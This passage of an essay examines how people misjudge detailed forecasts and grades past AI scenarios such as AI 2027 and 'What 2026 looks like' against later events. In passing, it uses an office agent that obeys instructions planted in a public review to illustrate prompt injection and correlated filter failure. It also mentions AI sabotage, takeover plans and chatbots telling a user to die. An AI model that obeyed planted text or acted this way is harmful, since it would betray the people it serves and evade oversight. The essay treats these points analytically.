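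These participants weren't experts, and each spent about 20 minutes working alone. Still, the result is a problem for any method that discards "implausible" futures, as the Government Office for Science did when it cut 32 combinations to 13. The people making the cuts may remove whatever they think improbable, which would undermine the point of leaving probabilities out. Derbyshire and colleagues want planners to ask explicitly for surprises. They argue that a row for "other" scenarios, like the one Kaplan and Garrick added, shows that the list is incomplete but doesn't help anyone anticipate what is missing. Asking for surprises produces wider ranges, although a wider range can still miss what happens.

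### Readers who see only one AI scenario

Many people who read about the future of AI read a single vivid scenario. None of these experiments used scenarios about AI, but the freight workshops suggest how such readers might respond. Experienced professionals tended to shift their views toward whatever suited the one future they had studied. Those who had been certain beforehand shifted least, so an official who is new to AI may shift more. However, the freight experts spent hours discussing their scenario in a group, and someone who reads one alone may be less affected.

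An official who reads only Take-Off, where a single American partnership controls the most advanced systems, might favor a power to halt dangerous training. In Open Frontier, companies in many countries build capable models that anyone can download, so halting one company would achieve little. An official who reads only that scenario might prefer to spend the same budget on protecting hospitals from cyberattacks. Reading both would show the officials that protecting hospitals is useful in either future, and that a power to halt training depends on few companies being able to build the best systems.

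Neither official is likely to notice the problem without help. Kuhn and Sniezek's students became more confident after using even one scenario. A story with two endings only partly solves the problem. Both endings of AI 2027, for example, follow from the same rapid progress, so a reader who knows both still hasn't tested a plan against a world where AI improves slowly.

A government could measure this effect at little cost. It could ask 60 officials to write down what they would do about AI, then give 20 a scenario of rapid progress, 20 a scenario of slow progress, and 20 an ordinary briefing with no scenario. All three groups would discuss policy for the same length of time and answer again before seeing the other groups' material. The third group would be the control group that the freight workshops lacked.

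## Whether added detail makes a scenario less reliable

An official who reads only one vivid scenario may plan for the wrong future and overestimate how likely that scenario is. Critics think detail makes this worse. Each added detail is one more thing that can turn out wrong, so it makes the scenario less likely to come true, even though it often makes the scenario more convincing.

The best-known writers of AI scenarios don't expect a whole story to come true. Kokotajlo thought events would soon diverge from his 2021 scenario, and Lifland gave one important part of AI 2027 a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, points out that nobody associated with the scenario is more than 95 percent sure of transformative AI within twenty years, although the story has it arriving in under three. The implied answer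 to the critics is that readers should judge a story's claims one at a time. The two sides are discussing different quantities, the probability of the whole story and the probability of each claim, and simple arithmetic shows how much these can differ.

### Ten claims at 80 percent

Suppose a scenario makes ten independent claims, each with an 80 percent chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, but the expected number of correct claims is eight. At least one of the scenario's claims is therefore probably wrong, even though most of them are probably right.

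Now suppose all ten claims depend completely on one assumption, such as continued rapid AI progress, so that either all of them are right or none is. The whole story then has an 80 percent chance of being true, and the expected number of correct claims is still eight.

Most real stories fall between these extremes. Suppose the assumption has an 80 percent chance of being true, and each claim has a 95 percent chance of being true if the assumption is true and a 20 percent chance if the assumption is false. Each claim still has an overall chance of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 80 percent. The chance that all ten hold is 0.8 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.2¹⁰, or about 48 percent.

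| How the ten claims are related | Expected number right | Chance that all ten are right | Chance that five or fewer are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8 | 11% | 3% |
| Partly dependent on one assumption | 8 | 48% | 20% |
| Completely dependent on one assumption | 8 | 80% | 20% |

A reader who grades a whole scenario as true or false will usually grade it false, and will give one with nine correct claims out of ten the same grade as one with none. Scoring each claim separately avoids this, but the count can mislead when the claims share an assumption. If all ten claims rest on rapid AI progress and nine are right, the writer has made one good judgment about AI progress and drawn sensible conclusions from it. That is less impressive than nine independent successes, and weaker evidence of how well the writer will do on a different subject.

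A careful reader will therefore look first for the assumption that the most claims depend on. In AI 2027, this is the pace of AI progress. The automation of AI research, the signs of sabotage and the committee's vote all require AI to become very capable by 2027, so if AI improves more slowly, all three dates will be too early.

One claim can also make another less likely. A story in which a company keeps its work secret and the public is frightened enough to demand new laws may be less likely than the product of the two claims' probabilities. With ten claims at 80 percent each, the chance that all of them hold can be anything from zero to 80 percent, depending on how they are related. It can never be higher than the chance of the least likely claim, because the whole story can't be true unless that claim is.

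Adding a claim doesn't reduce the probability of the claims already there. The detail that Ruth Pell was shopping for ovens doesn't make the theft at Hadley less likely, and nobody would call the story a bad forecast if the real victim wanted refrigerators. Colin Wray's lost week matters much more, because if he had spent it working out who needed which records, the planted review might have got the fraudster nothing.

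### Why an added cause is convincing

People often violate what Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called the conjunction rule, which is that two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. They tested more than 3,000 people on it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*.

In the most famous problem, 142 undergraduates read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and took part in antinuclear demonstrations. The students had to say whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how well a description fits Linda and treat that as its probability.

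Their experiments on forecasts are closer to AI scenarios. In April 1982 they asked 245 students about events in 1983. One group estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average answer was 2.2 percent for the flood and 3.1 percent for the earthquake and flood, even though the first question covered floods from any cause.

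That July, Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Those asked about a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union gave it an average probability of 0.14 percent. Those asked about both a Russian invasion of Poland and a break in relations gave the combination 0.47 percent, more than three times as much. A 30 percent fall in American oil consumption got an average of 0.22 percent on its own and 0.36 percent when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the oil effect was smaller because anyone who imagines such a fall will think of higher prices without being prompted.

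Another of their problems, about a businessman under police investigation, supports this. Some students judged how likely it was that he had killed an employee, and others how likely it was that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police. Half of the students who saw the motive ranked the killing as more likely than the man being a drug addict, compared with 23 percent of those who didn't. Across problems of this type, adding a motive or cause tended to raise the estimate when it was reasonable, fairly likely in itself, and something readers wouldn't immediately have thought of.

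A good scenario writer looks for that sort of detail. Wray's lost week is a small example. It is believable, few readers would have thought of it, and it makes the theft feel inevitable.

The forecasting experiments show that the two groups' answers can't both be right, but they don't show which group was wrong. The people who read about Poland may have overestimated the danger, or those who saw the bare question may have underestimated it because they didn't think of what could cause a break in relations. Tversky and Kahneman allowed for both kinds of error. Similarly, a skeptic who becomes more worried after reading AI 2027 may have been misled by a good story or may have learned of a possibility that the phrase "AI catastrophe" hadn't brought to mind, and the experiments can't show which.

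Tversky and Kahneman also designed their problems to produce the error, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary life. Each forecasting question added only one event to another, and no participant in these studies read a long scenario with footnotes.

### What reduces the error

Expert knowledge did little to prevent this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 doctors to rank the likelihood of possible symptoms in patients with particular conditions. One patient had blood clots in the lung, which often cause shortness of breath and very rarely cause partial paralysis. Doctors usually ranked partial paralysis with shortness of breath as more likely than partial paralysis alone. Across five such problems, the error rate averaged 91 percent.

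Misreading doesn't seem to explain the doctors' mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of them how they had read "paralysis", and 60 said they had allowed for other symptoms rather than taking it to mean paralysis alone. Some students may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist", but misreading explains less well why people make the same mistake when choosing a bet. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students which statement about Linda they would bet on if they could win $10 by being right, 56 percent still chose the feminist bank teller.

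Rewording the question can make this mistake much less common. In one problem, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent gave a higher figure for the men who met both conditions. When the question asked how many out of 100 men instead, only 25 percent made the mistake. When students also had to estimate the number of men over 55 first, 11 percent did.

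A reader of the Hadley story could similarly estimate how many of 100 firms that give an office agent their whole customer database will lose records this year in any way, and how many will lose them to a planted review. The second number should be smaller, and a reader who writes both down is more likely to notice if it isn't. This is harder to do for the end of the world, because there is no group of comparable cases to imagine.

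Tversky and Kahneman thought a prediction of 6 to 9 percent inflation could be more useful than one of 3 to 12 percent, although the wider range is more likely to contain the answer. The same is true of scenarios. "AI will cause problems at work" is almost certain to be right, but Wray couldn't have acted on it. The claim that agents with broad access will obey text on public pages is more likely to be wrong, but he would have known from it what to fix. Writers have good reason to include such details, as long as readers don't treat their usefulness as evidence that they are true.

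Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios favor plans that work. A story can follow a plan through a series of likely steps, while the plan may fail for dozens of reasons, each unlikely. Suppose an international agreement on AI depends on ten independent safeguards, each 95 percent reliable. A writer can believably describe all ten working, but there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will fail. This bias can make both a safety plan and an AI's plan to take over look too likely to succeed.

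### Too many futures for Canada

Scenario planners might reply that they write several futures so that no single one dominates. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who measured political experts' forecasts over two decades, describes his test of this idea in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He had experts imagine various ways Canada might break up and various futures for the Japanese economy.

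The economist Bryan Caplan reports in *Mind Wide Open*, a blog post about the book, that experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent before the exercise. Afterward, the average expert's probabilities for Canada's futures added up to 158 percent. Every outcome had come to seem more likely, but the probabilities can't all rise when only one outcome can happen.

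Tetlock's explanation was that the experts began with a vague idea, the breakup of Canada, and moved on to increasingly specific versions of it, such as one in which Quebec secedes and Alberta starts to think about the United States. Each version is easy to picture, but picturing one makes it hard to keep the others in mind. LeCompte, in a review also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the totals rose further when the scenarios were more detailed, and that imagining change raised probabilities more than imagining that things would stay the same.

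The obvious correction is to divide every probability by the total. If a hypothetical expert's probabilities add up to 158 percent, an outcome they gave 40 percent would become 40 ÷ 1.58, or about 25 percent.

| Outcome | Before the exercise | After the exercise | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 60% | 68% | 43% |
| Breakup, first route | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Breakup, second route | 12% | 30% | 19% |
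| Breakup, third route | 8% | 20% | 13% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

The rescaled column adds up correctly, but the chance of a breakup has risen from 40 to 57 percent even though the expert has learned nothing new about Canada. Rescaling works only if the exercise inflated every answer by the same factor. If it inflated the probabilities of breakup more, as LeCompte's account suggests, they remain too high after rescaling. An analyst who sees only the last column cannot detect this.

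Tetlock divided his experts into "foxes", who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves, and "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big theory. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but the exercise affected them more. LeCompte reports that when Tetlock pointed out the contradictory totals, hedgehogs tended to return to their original answers, while foxes moved toward the relative probabilities they had formed during the exercise, much as the expert in the table does.

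Canada didn't break up, so the hedgehogs look better. In the invented example, the Brier score for a breakup would worsen from 0.4² = 0.16 to 0.57² = 0.32. But one outcome doesn't show that 57 percent was too high, because an event with that probability fails to happen 43 percent of the time. According to LeCompte, there is limited evidence that the exercises made forecasts less accurate. The evidence that they made experts contradict themselves is much stronger, because probabilities that should total 100 percent but total 158 are inconsistent whatever happens.

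People tend to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. The one benefit of the exercises was that imagining how past events could have gone differently partly corrected these memories. This could help someone reviewing an old AI scenario who is sure, in hindsight, that they predicted everything that happened.

### Forty-five minutes of training

A much larger experiment gave a more favorable result. In 2011, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, began sponsoring a forecasting tournament on world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the methods of one competing group, which included Tetlock. Forecasters answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012, and could update their answers until each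 question closed.

In Year 1, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 survey forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The researchers also randomly assigned each forecaster to work alone, to work alone but see the range of other people's forecasts, or to work in a team.

Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities, use decision trees and avoid predicting too much change. It also taught them to keep the probabilities of competing outcomes from totaling more than 100 percent. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from several sources, extend existing trends and watch for overconfidence.

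Forecasters with scenario training were more accurate than those with no training, and forecasters with probability training were more accurate still. Both differences were statistically significant. These comparisons used scores adjusted for question difficulty, because forecasters chose which questions to answer.

The raw Brier scores below come from questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues added the squared errors for every possible answer, so their scores can range from 0 to 2, and a forecaster who answers 50 percent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

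| Forecasters | When they made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | First week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Alone | Middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone | Last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | First week | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Middle two weeks | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
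| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Last week | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| In teams | First week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In teams | Middle two weeks | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| In teams | Last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Scenario training helped most in the first week, when forecasters had the least information. In the middle weeks it made almost no difference, and in the last week teams with this training did slightly worse than untrained teams. Imagining several futures may be most useful before the news has ruled some of them out, but the researchers didn't test this, and differences of 0.02 between individual cells could easily be chance. Probability training did at least as well as scenario training in all nine rows.

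The trial doesn't isolate the effect of writing stories, because the course that taught people to imagine futures also warned them against the mistake Tetlock's experts had made with Canada. Either part could have produced the improvement. If both were necessary, that would explain why scenarios helped in the tournament but caused confusion in Tetlock's exercise. But the groups also differed in other ways. The tournament recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree, many of them from outside politics, and scored them on questions that stayed open for about three months on average.

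The forecasters were also making their own scenarios to answer a question someone else had chosen. Reading a finished story is different, because the writer has already decided which possibilities deserve attention. The trial supports encouraging analysts to imagine more futures and check their probabilities, but not giving a minister one long scenario and asking how likely it is.

A detailed story can miss an event that a broader forecast covers. In September 2011, forecasters estimated the chance of a deadly confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent, roughly how often such events had occurred in other four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman caught working illegally in South Korean waters stabbed a coast guard officer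 to death with a piece of broken glass. A scenario writer would have been very unlikely to invent that, and a story about a naval battle would have been wrong in nearly every detail. The forecasters' question covered the stabbing because it didn't specify how a confrontation would happen.

### Whether formal models escape the problem

Formal models also consist of details, and adding more can raise or lower the probability they produce. An extra step lowers it if every step has to happen, which is why critics distrusted Carlsmith's multiplication of the probabilities of each step, but an extra route to the same outcome raises it if any one route would be enough.

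Suppose Wray asks an analyst how likely Hadley is to lose its customer records this year. The analyst lists four independent routes, gives each a 5 percent chance, and gets 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19 percent. A more thorough colleague divides the same routes into ten. Each route is now narrower and should have a smaller probability, but the colleague can picture all ten and gives each 5 percent. The total rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent, although the company's security hasn't changed. Tetlock's experts made a similar mistake when they imagined the breakup of Canada one route at a time.

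Models do make such errors easier to catch. The branches at each fork of an event tree have to add up to 100 percent, so a modeler would see that a total of 158 percent was wrong, while someone who reads five separate stories may never add up their probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman thought that breaking a problem into parts and calculating gave some protection, but that the estimates for the parts would always involve some intuition. A spreadsheet can rescale the estimates to total 100 percent, as the table for Canada does, but every estimate could still be wrong.

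A simple check is to estimate the total before listing the routes. If Wray's analyst first puts the chance of losing the records in any way at 15 percent, and the ten routes then add up to 40 percent, at least one figure needs to change. The analyst might have forgotten some routes when making the first estimate, or listing more routes might have inflated the total. To find out, the analyst has to go back to the evidence for each route. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) similarly propose that scenario planners write plausible futures and then judge how likely each one is.

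Shared assumptions cause as much trouble in a threat model as in a scenario. Suppose Hadley installs four filters to stop planted instructions, and each misses 10 percent of them. If the filters fail independently, all four will miss the same instruction once in 10,000 attempts. But if they all run on the same language model and misclassify the same sentences, they may fail together once in ten attempts, which is 1,000 times as often. Listing the filters in four separate rows makes them look independent, and estimating each row more carefully won't reveal that they share a weakness.

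## Which details past scenarios got right

Experiments on students and freight experts measure how people react to scenarios, but finding out how often a scenario's claims come true requires checking an old one claim by claim. Three AI scenarios are well known and old enough for this: Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like*, AI 2027, and *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Only the first covers a period that is nearly over. The most dramatic events in the other two are set in 2027 or later, so only their less dramatic early claims can be checked so far.

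### Kokotajlo's forecasts from 2021

The fullest check of Kokotajlo's essay is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). It picks out everything in the chapters on 2022, 2023 and 2024 that could count as a meaningful prediction and judges whether each came true.

| Grade | Claims about 2022 | Claims about 2023 | Claims about 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
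| Partly correct or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All grades | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The last column here is the sum of the three years. The published totals for the three grades are 19, 8 and 6, which add up to 33, but the grader gives the overall total as 35. The grader mentions 33 predictions elsewhere, so the mistake may be in one of the yearly counts and not in the totals. The discrepancy makes little difference to the result, because 19 correct claims are 54 percent of 35 and 58 percent of 33.

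Kokotajlo's predictions were less accurate for later years. He got 78 percent of his claims about 2022 completely right, but only 44 percent of his claims about 2024.

Some of the correct predictions were unusual for someone writing a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo expected AI revenue in 2023 to be high enough to recover training costs within about a year. He predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, and a reader of the grading pointed out that xAI's Grok-2 had used about 3 × 10²⁵. He imagined that in 2025 developers would lose interest in ever bigger models and let models run longer before answering, in groups he called bureaucracies. Collier also credits him with foreseeing American restrictions on selling AI chips to China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022.

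Kokotajlo's worst misses concern society. In the essay, AI propaganda and censorship grow so much between 2024 and 2026 that American liberals and conservatives use separate technology, and a religious coalition builds its own internet. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had basically missed on this. Elon Musk did buy Twitter, but plenty of left-wing users stayed, and AI wasn't what drove people apart. He also said he was still very unsure how much effect AI propaganda had had, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. A prediction about harm can therefore be hard to grade even after the predicted date has passed.

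Kokotajlo was also wrong to predict that new factories would ease the chip shortage by 2024. The grader counted seven that opened between 2022 and 2024. Three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, but none could make the most advanced ones. Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long physical things take. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing out that he had underestimated how quickly people would take up AI. He had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would be talking to chatbots in 2026, and by his count the number was already in the billions.

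The grader skimmed the list without counting and had the impression that the specific technical claims were more accurate than the ones about society. The examples fit that impression.

Even the technical claims became less reliable as they became more specific. Kokotajlo correctly expected capable AI agents in 2025, but he thought developers would make them by training language models on games, particularly the board game Diplomacy. Developers used math, programming and web research instead. An AI that played Diplomacy well appeared in 2022, but developers didn't build the 2025 agents from it. Kokotajlo's broader prediction, that developers would train language models by rewarding them for finishing tasks, was right. A reader of the essay in 2021 would have found the detail about games more vivid, but didn't need it.

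One person did all the scoring in about an hour, mostly by intuition, with an occasional web search. Lifland, by then Kokotajlo's colleague, looked at some of the scores, and the grader changed several as a result. A second grader might have reached different answers. Kokotajlo's claim that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024 is one of the three that impressed the grader most, but Collier counts it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models. Kokotajlo agreed with her.

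Deciding what counts as a prediction is also a matter of judgment. When the grader used an AI model, o3-mini, to search the chapters for predictions, it found two that he had overlooked. It also scored the claims for 2022 and 2023, and its correctness scores differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. Some of that gap must be due to the model's limitations, because it couldn't search the web and had no information from after October 2023.

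### AI 2027 after sixteen months

AI 2027 contains many more numbers, and its writers have graded it twice. AI Futures Project published the first grading, which covers the predictions for 2025, in February 2026. Most of the figures in the table below come from that grading. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems. Annualized revenue is roughly a month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

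| Detail | In AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's margin over its American rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

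The programming forecast was the clearest overestimate. The best score was about 72 percent when the scenario appeared, so the forecast implied a rise of 13 points in a few months, but the actual rise was 2.5 points. Revenue, by contrast, exceeded the forecast. The 2026 figures come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. By then, Anthropic had replaced OpenAI as the leading company.

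To combine results like these, the group estimated a pace multiplier for each prediction. Its headline figure in February was about 0.65. Seven of the scenario's 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 0.75 and the median 0.84. The group preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power couldn't dominate, and this gave between 0.58 and 0.66. That is sensible because the main uncertainty is what a given amount of computing power will achieve. But depending on the averaging method, the same 15 results can support a claim that the scenario was somewhat too fast or that it was far too fast.

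In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Progress had probably gained on the scenario by then, since revenue certainly had, but the two headline figures exaggerate how much. The update also removed the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025, and its new range covers several ways of averaging. The fairest comparison is with February's full range across methods, 58 to 84 percent, which overlaps most of the new one.

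The scenario's qualitative claims are harder to summarize, but its description of AI agents in mid-2025 was accurate. It described them as impressive in demonstrations, unreliable in practice and slow to win ordinary users, while programmers began to depend on more specialized agents. The scenario's writers also thought their chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very close to what happened.

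Their chapter on mid-2026 was less accurate. In it, China's leader commits fully to AI, begins to nationalize the country's AI research, and has a huge data center built beside a nuclear power plant. Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of this by August, though they said they weren't China experts. They judged the chapter about right on one detail, how far Chinese models trail American ones. The gap is six months in the story, and one index of AI ability put it at about four.

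The chapter also has OpenBrain protecting its models well enough to keep out top criminal groups and disloyal employees. Lifland and colleagues thought Anthropic and OpenAI fell short of this because neither was yet secure against current AI agents, though they said the companies might do better if only protection of the models' weights counted. By their own account, their largest numerical error was about public attention. They had expected far more Americans to name AI or technology as the country's most important problem, but the share who did barely changed in the survey they chose to track.

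The group has an obvious reason to be generous when grading its own scenario. It has little room to do so with numerical predictions, because anyone can look up a benchmark score and the group put its calculations in a public spreadsheet. Predictions made in words are easier to grade generously. For example, the scenario has companies "frequently" updating a model instead of finishing it, and the group counted this as correct because OpenAI probably built several releases on the same base. A reader objected that he had taken "frequently" to mean every day or every week, and would have given the claim a B.

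Easy predictions also raise the total. AI 2027 has a long passage on how a company writes down rules for its model and trains it to follow them. The group counted this as correct but admitted that it was already true when the scenario came out. The group also reported evidence against its prediction that late 2025 would have no incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. The prediction excluded cases in which users deliberately provoke the model, and the group left open whether that exclusion covered the Grok incident.

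*AI 2027 Update* (2026) was a friendlier review from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had been skeptical. The company had studied the group's estimates before publication and expected AI to outperform the best programmers only in about 2032. A year later, its reviewer found many of the details "scarily close" and moved that date to 2031.

AI 2027 best matches later events in its account of hacking, where the training that teaches a model to write code also makes it a good hacker. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems and web browsers. The company's testers said these skills had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic gave the model to about 40 organizations instead of releasing it to the public. OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, also withholds a dangerous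 model, but it does so in January 2027, nine months later than Anthropic did.

Other parallels are looser. In the scenario, the Pentagon quietly starts hiring OpenBrain in late 2026, while Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. In February 2026, the defense secretary labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it refused to let the military use its models in certain ways. Anthropic went to court, and a federal judge blocked the order. FutureSearch compares this to a passage in which people who sympathize with AI safety lose their positions inside OpenBrain. Both involve politics and safety, but the scenario describes action against individuals rather than a company.

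The reviewer acknowledged that he could not measure how many of a story's details were right. A list of parallels tends to make a scenario look more accurate than it is, because readers notice what matches more easily than what is missing. He did notice one omission, China.

### The date moves again

On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that real events might have moved ahead of their own scenario. They estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which was about five months ahead of the scenario. In February, this speedup had been one of the areas where reality was behind, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

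The new figure depends on an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, looking at internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. It found that since October 2025, the company's models had been gaining on a combined index of tests 1.9 times as fast as before, or about 29 points a year instead of 15. METR guessed that AI now accounted for about 80 percent of the extra speed. The calculation is then short:

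1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

Both inputs are uncertain. METR's 95 percent interval for the first runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and when it changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, the same formula gives an overall speed-up of only 8 percent. AI 2027 has AI making algorithmic progress 50 percent faster by early 2026. It attributes about half of all progress to algorithms, so that comes to roughly 25 percent overall, and a speed-up of 8 percent would put reality well behind the scenario. METR presents the second input, 80 percent, as a guess. It also removed from the public report its evidence for an important step in the argument, that growth in computing power can't explain the change.

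Lifland and colleagues nevertheless changed their forecasts sharply. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They count AI researchers as superhuman once a company would rather have only them than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

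Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's numerical model, which was the most aggressive. The old story was closer to the new estimate than the newer, more elaborate model was. One such success doesn't show that stories are better than models, especially since the estimate may turn out to be wrong.

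The date is the detail that has moved most. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for when AI could replace a company's programmers was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, and in August it became November 2027. Lifland's median went from early 2032 to January 2030 over the same period. Someone grading the scenario's year in January would have called it at least two years too early, and someone grading it in November would have called it about right. Both would have been comparing one forecast with another, since the predicted event hasn't happened.

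### *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner's essay is closer to an argument than a story, but its dated sequence of events resembles the one in AI 2027. He considers it "strikingly plausible" that AI will be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In his sequence, the American government then starts a national AI project in 2027 or 2028, AI research accelerates, and superintelligence follows.

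His forecasts of trends have done well. He expected computing power for training to grow by half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) each year and algorithms to improve at the same rate, for a combined factor of 10 a year. Growth through 2025 roughly matched this, although individual models were up to a factor of three above or below his projection. He also expected data center spending to rise enormously, and companies have spent more than he projected.

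Whether he got revenue right depends on whether he meant one company or several combined. He sketched an AI business with annualized revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that in July, by Todd's count, but no single company had reached it by September. In March, when the two companies' combined rate was at most about $60 billion, the revenue figure had looked like his clearest miss.

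His weakest forecast was about who would have access to the technology. He thought models that anyone can download would fade because the leading American companies' secret methods would put them too far ahead. Instead, Chinese developers have kept releasing free models only a few months behind the best American ones. The very best models are still proprietary, but much of the essay's policy advice is about guarding secrets so that America keeps a lasting lead. Guarding them gains only a few months if a rival can then download something nearly as good. AI 2027, published ten months after the essay, made a better guess. In its scenario, a downloadable model catches up with OpenBrain's previous public one in early 2026.

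The government project hadn't appeared by mid-2026, but its deadline hadn't passed. A tally of the essay's eight main predictions at the two-year mark would show three on track, one wrong and four undecided. The settled ones are mostly about quantities that researchers already tracked, while most of the undecided ones are about what governments and very advanced AI will do. A scorecard compiled today therefore barely tests the part of the essay that made it famous. People who have graded the essay also relied on AI models for much of the research, which made the grading faster but no easier to trust.

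### How forecasters without a story did

A scenario can be inaccurate and still be better than the alternatives. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends, surveyed 421 people about where AI would be at the end of the year. They gave numerical forecasts without a narrative. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts with what happened.

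| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 matches a human expert's reference solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
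| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The AI Futures Project's AI 2027 forecast scores on three of these tests, though for early 2026 rather than the end of 2025: 80 percent on OSWorld (computer use), 85 percent on Cybench (hacking) and 1.3 on RE-Bench (research tasks). Compared with the results in the table, the scenario was closer on hacking and computer use, and the survey was closer on research tasks. Both were too high on programming. The scenario was more accurate on revenue, but it came out a few months after the survey and used more recent data. There is no sign that writing a scenario made its forecasts much more or less accurate than those of the survey respondents, who simply wrote down a guess.

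The survey doesn't represent typical opinion, because most respondents were early in AI-related careers and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They shared much of the worldview behind AI 2027 and made similar mistakes, such as expecting the public to worry about AI sooner than it did.

Respondents predicted risk ratings less accurately than benchmark results. OpenAI rates the risk of its own models in several areas, and respondents gave the probability that it would raise each rating during 2025. The median answers were 60 percent for hacking, 65 for autonomy, and 30 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) ÷ 3, or 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. Three questions are far too few to rank forecasters, but most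 of the error came from the third, where respondents didn't expect AI to give novices much help with biological weapons.

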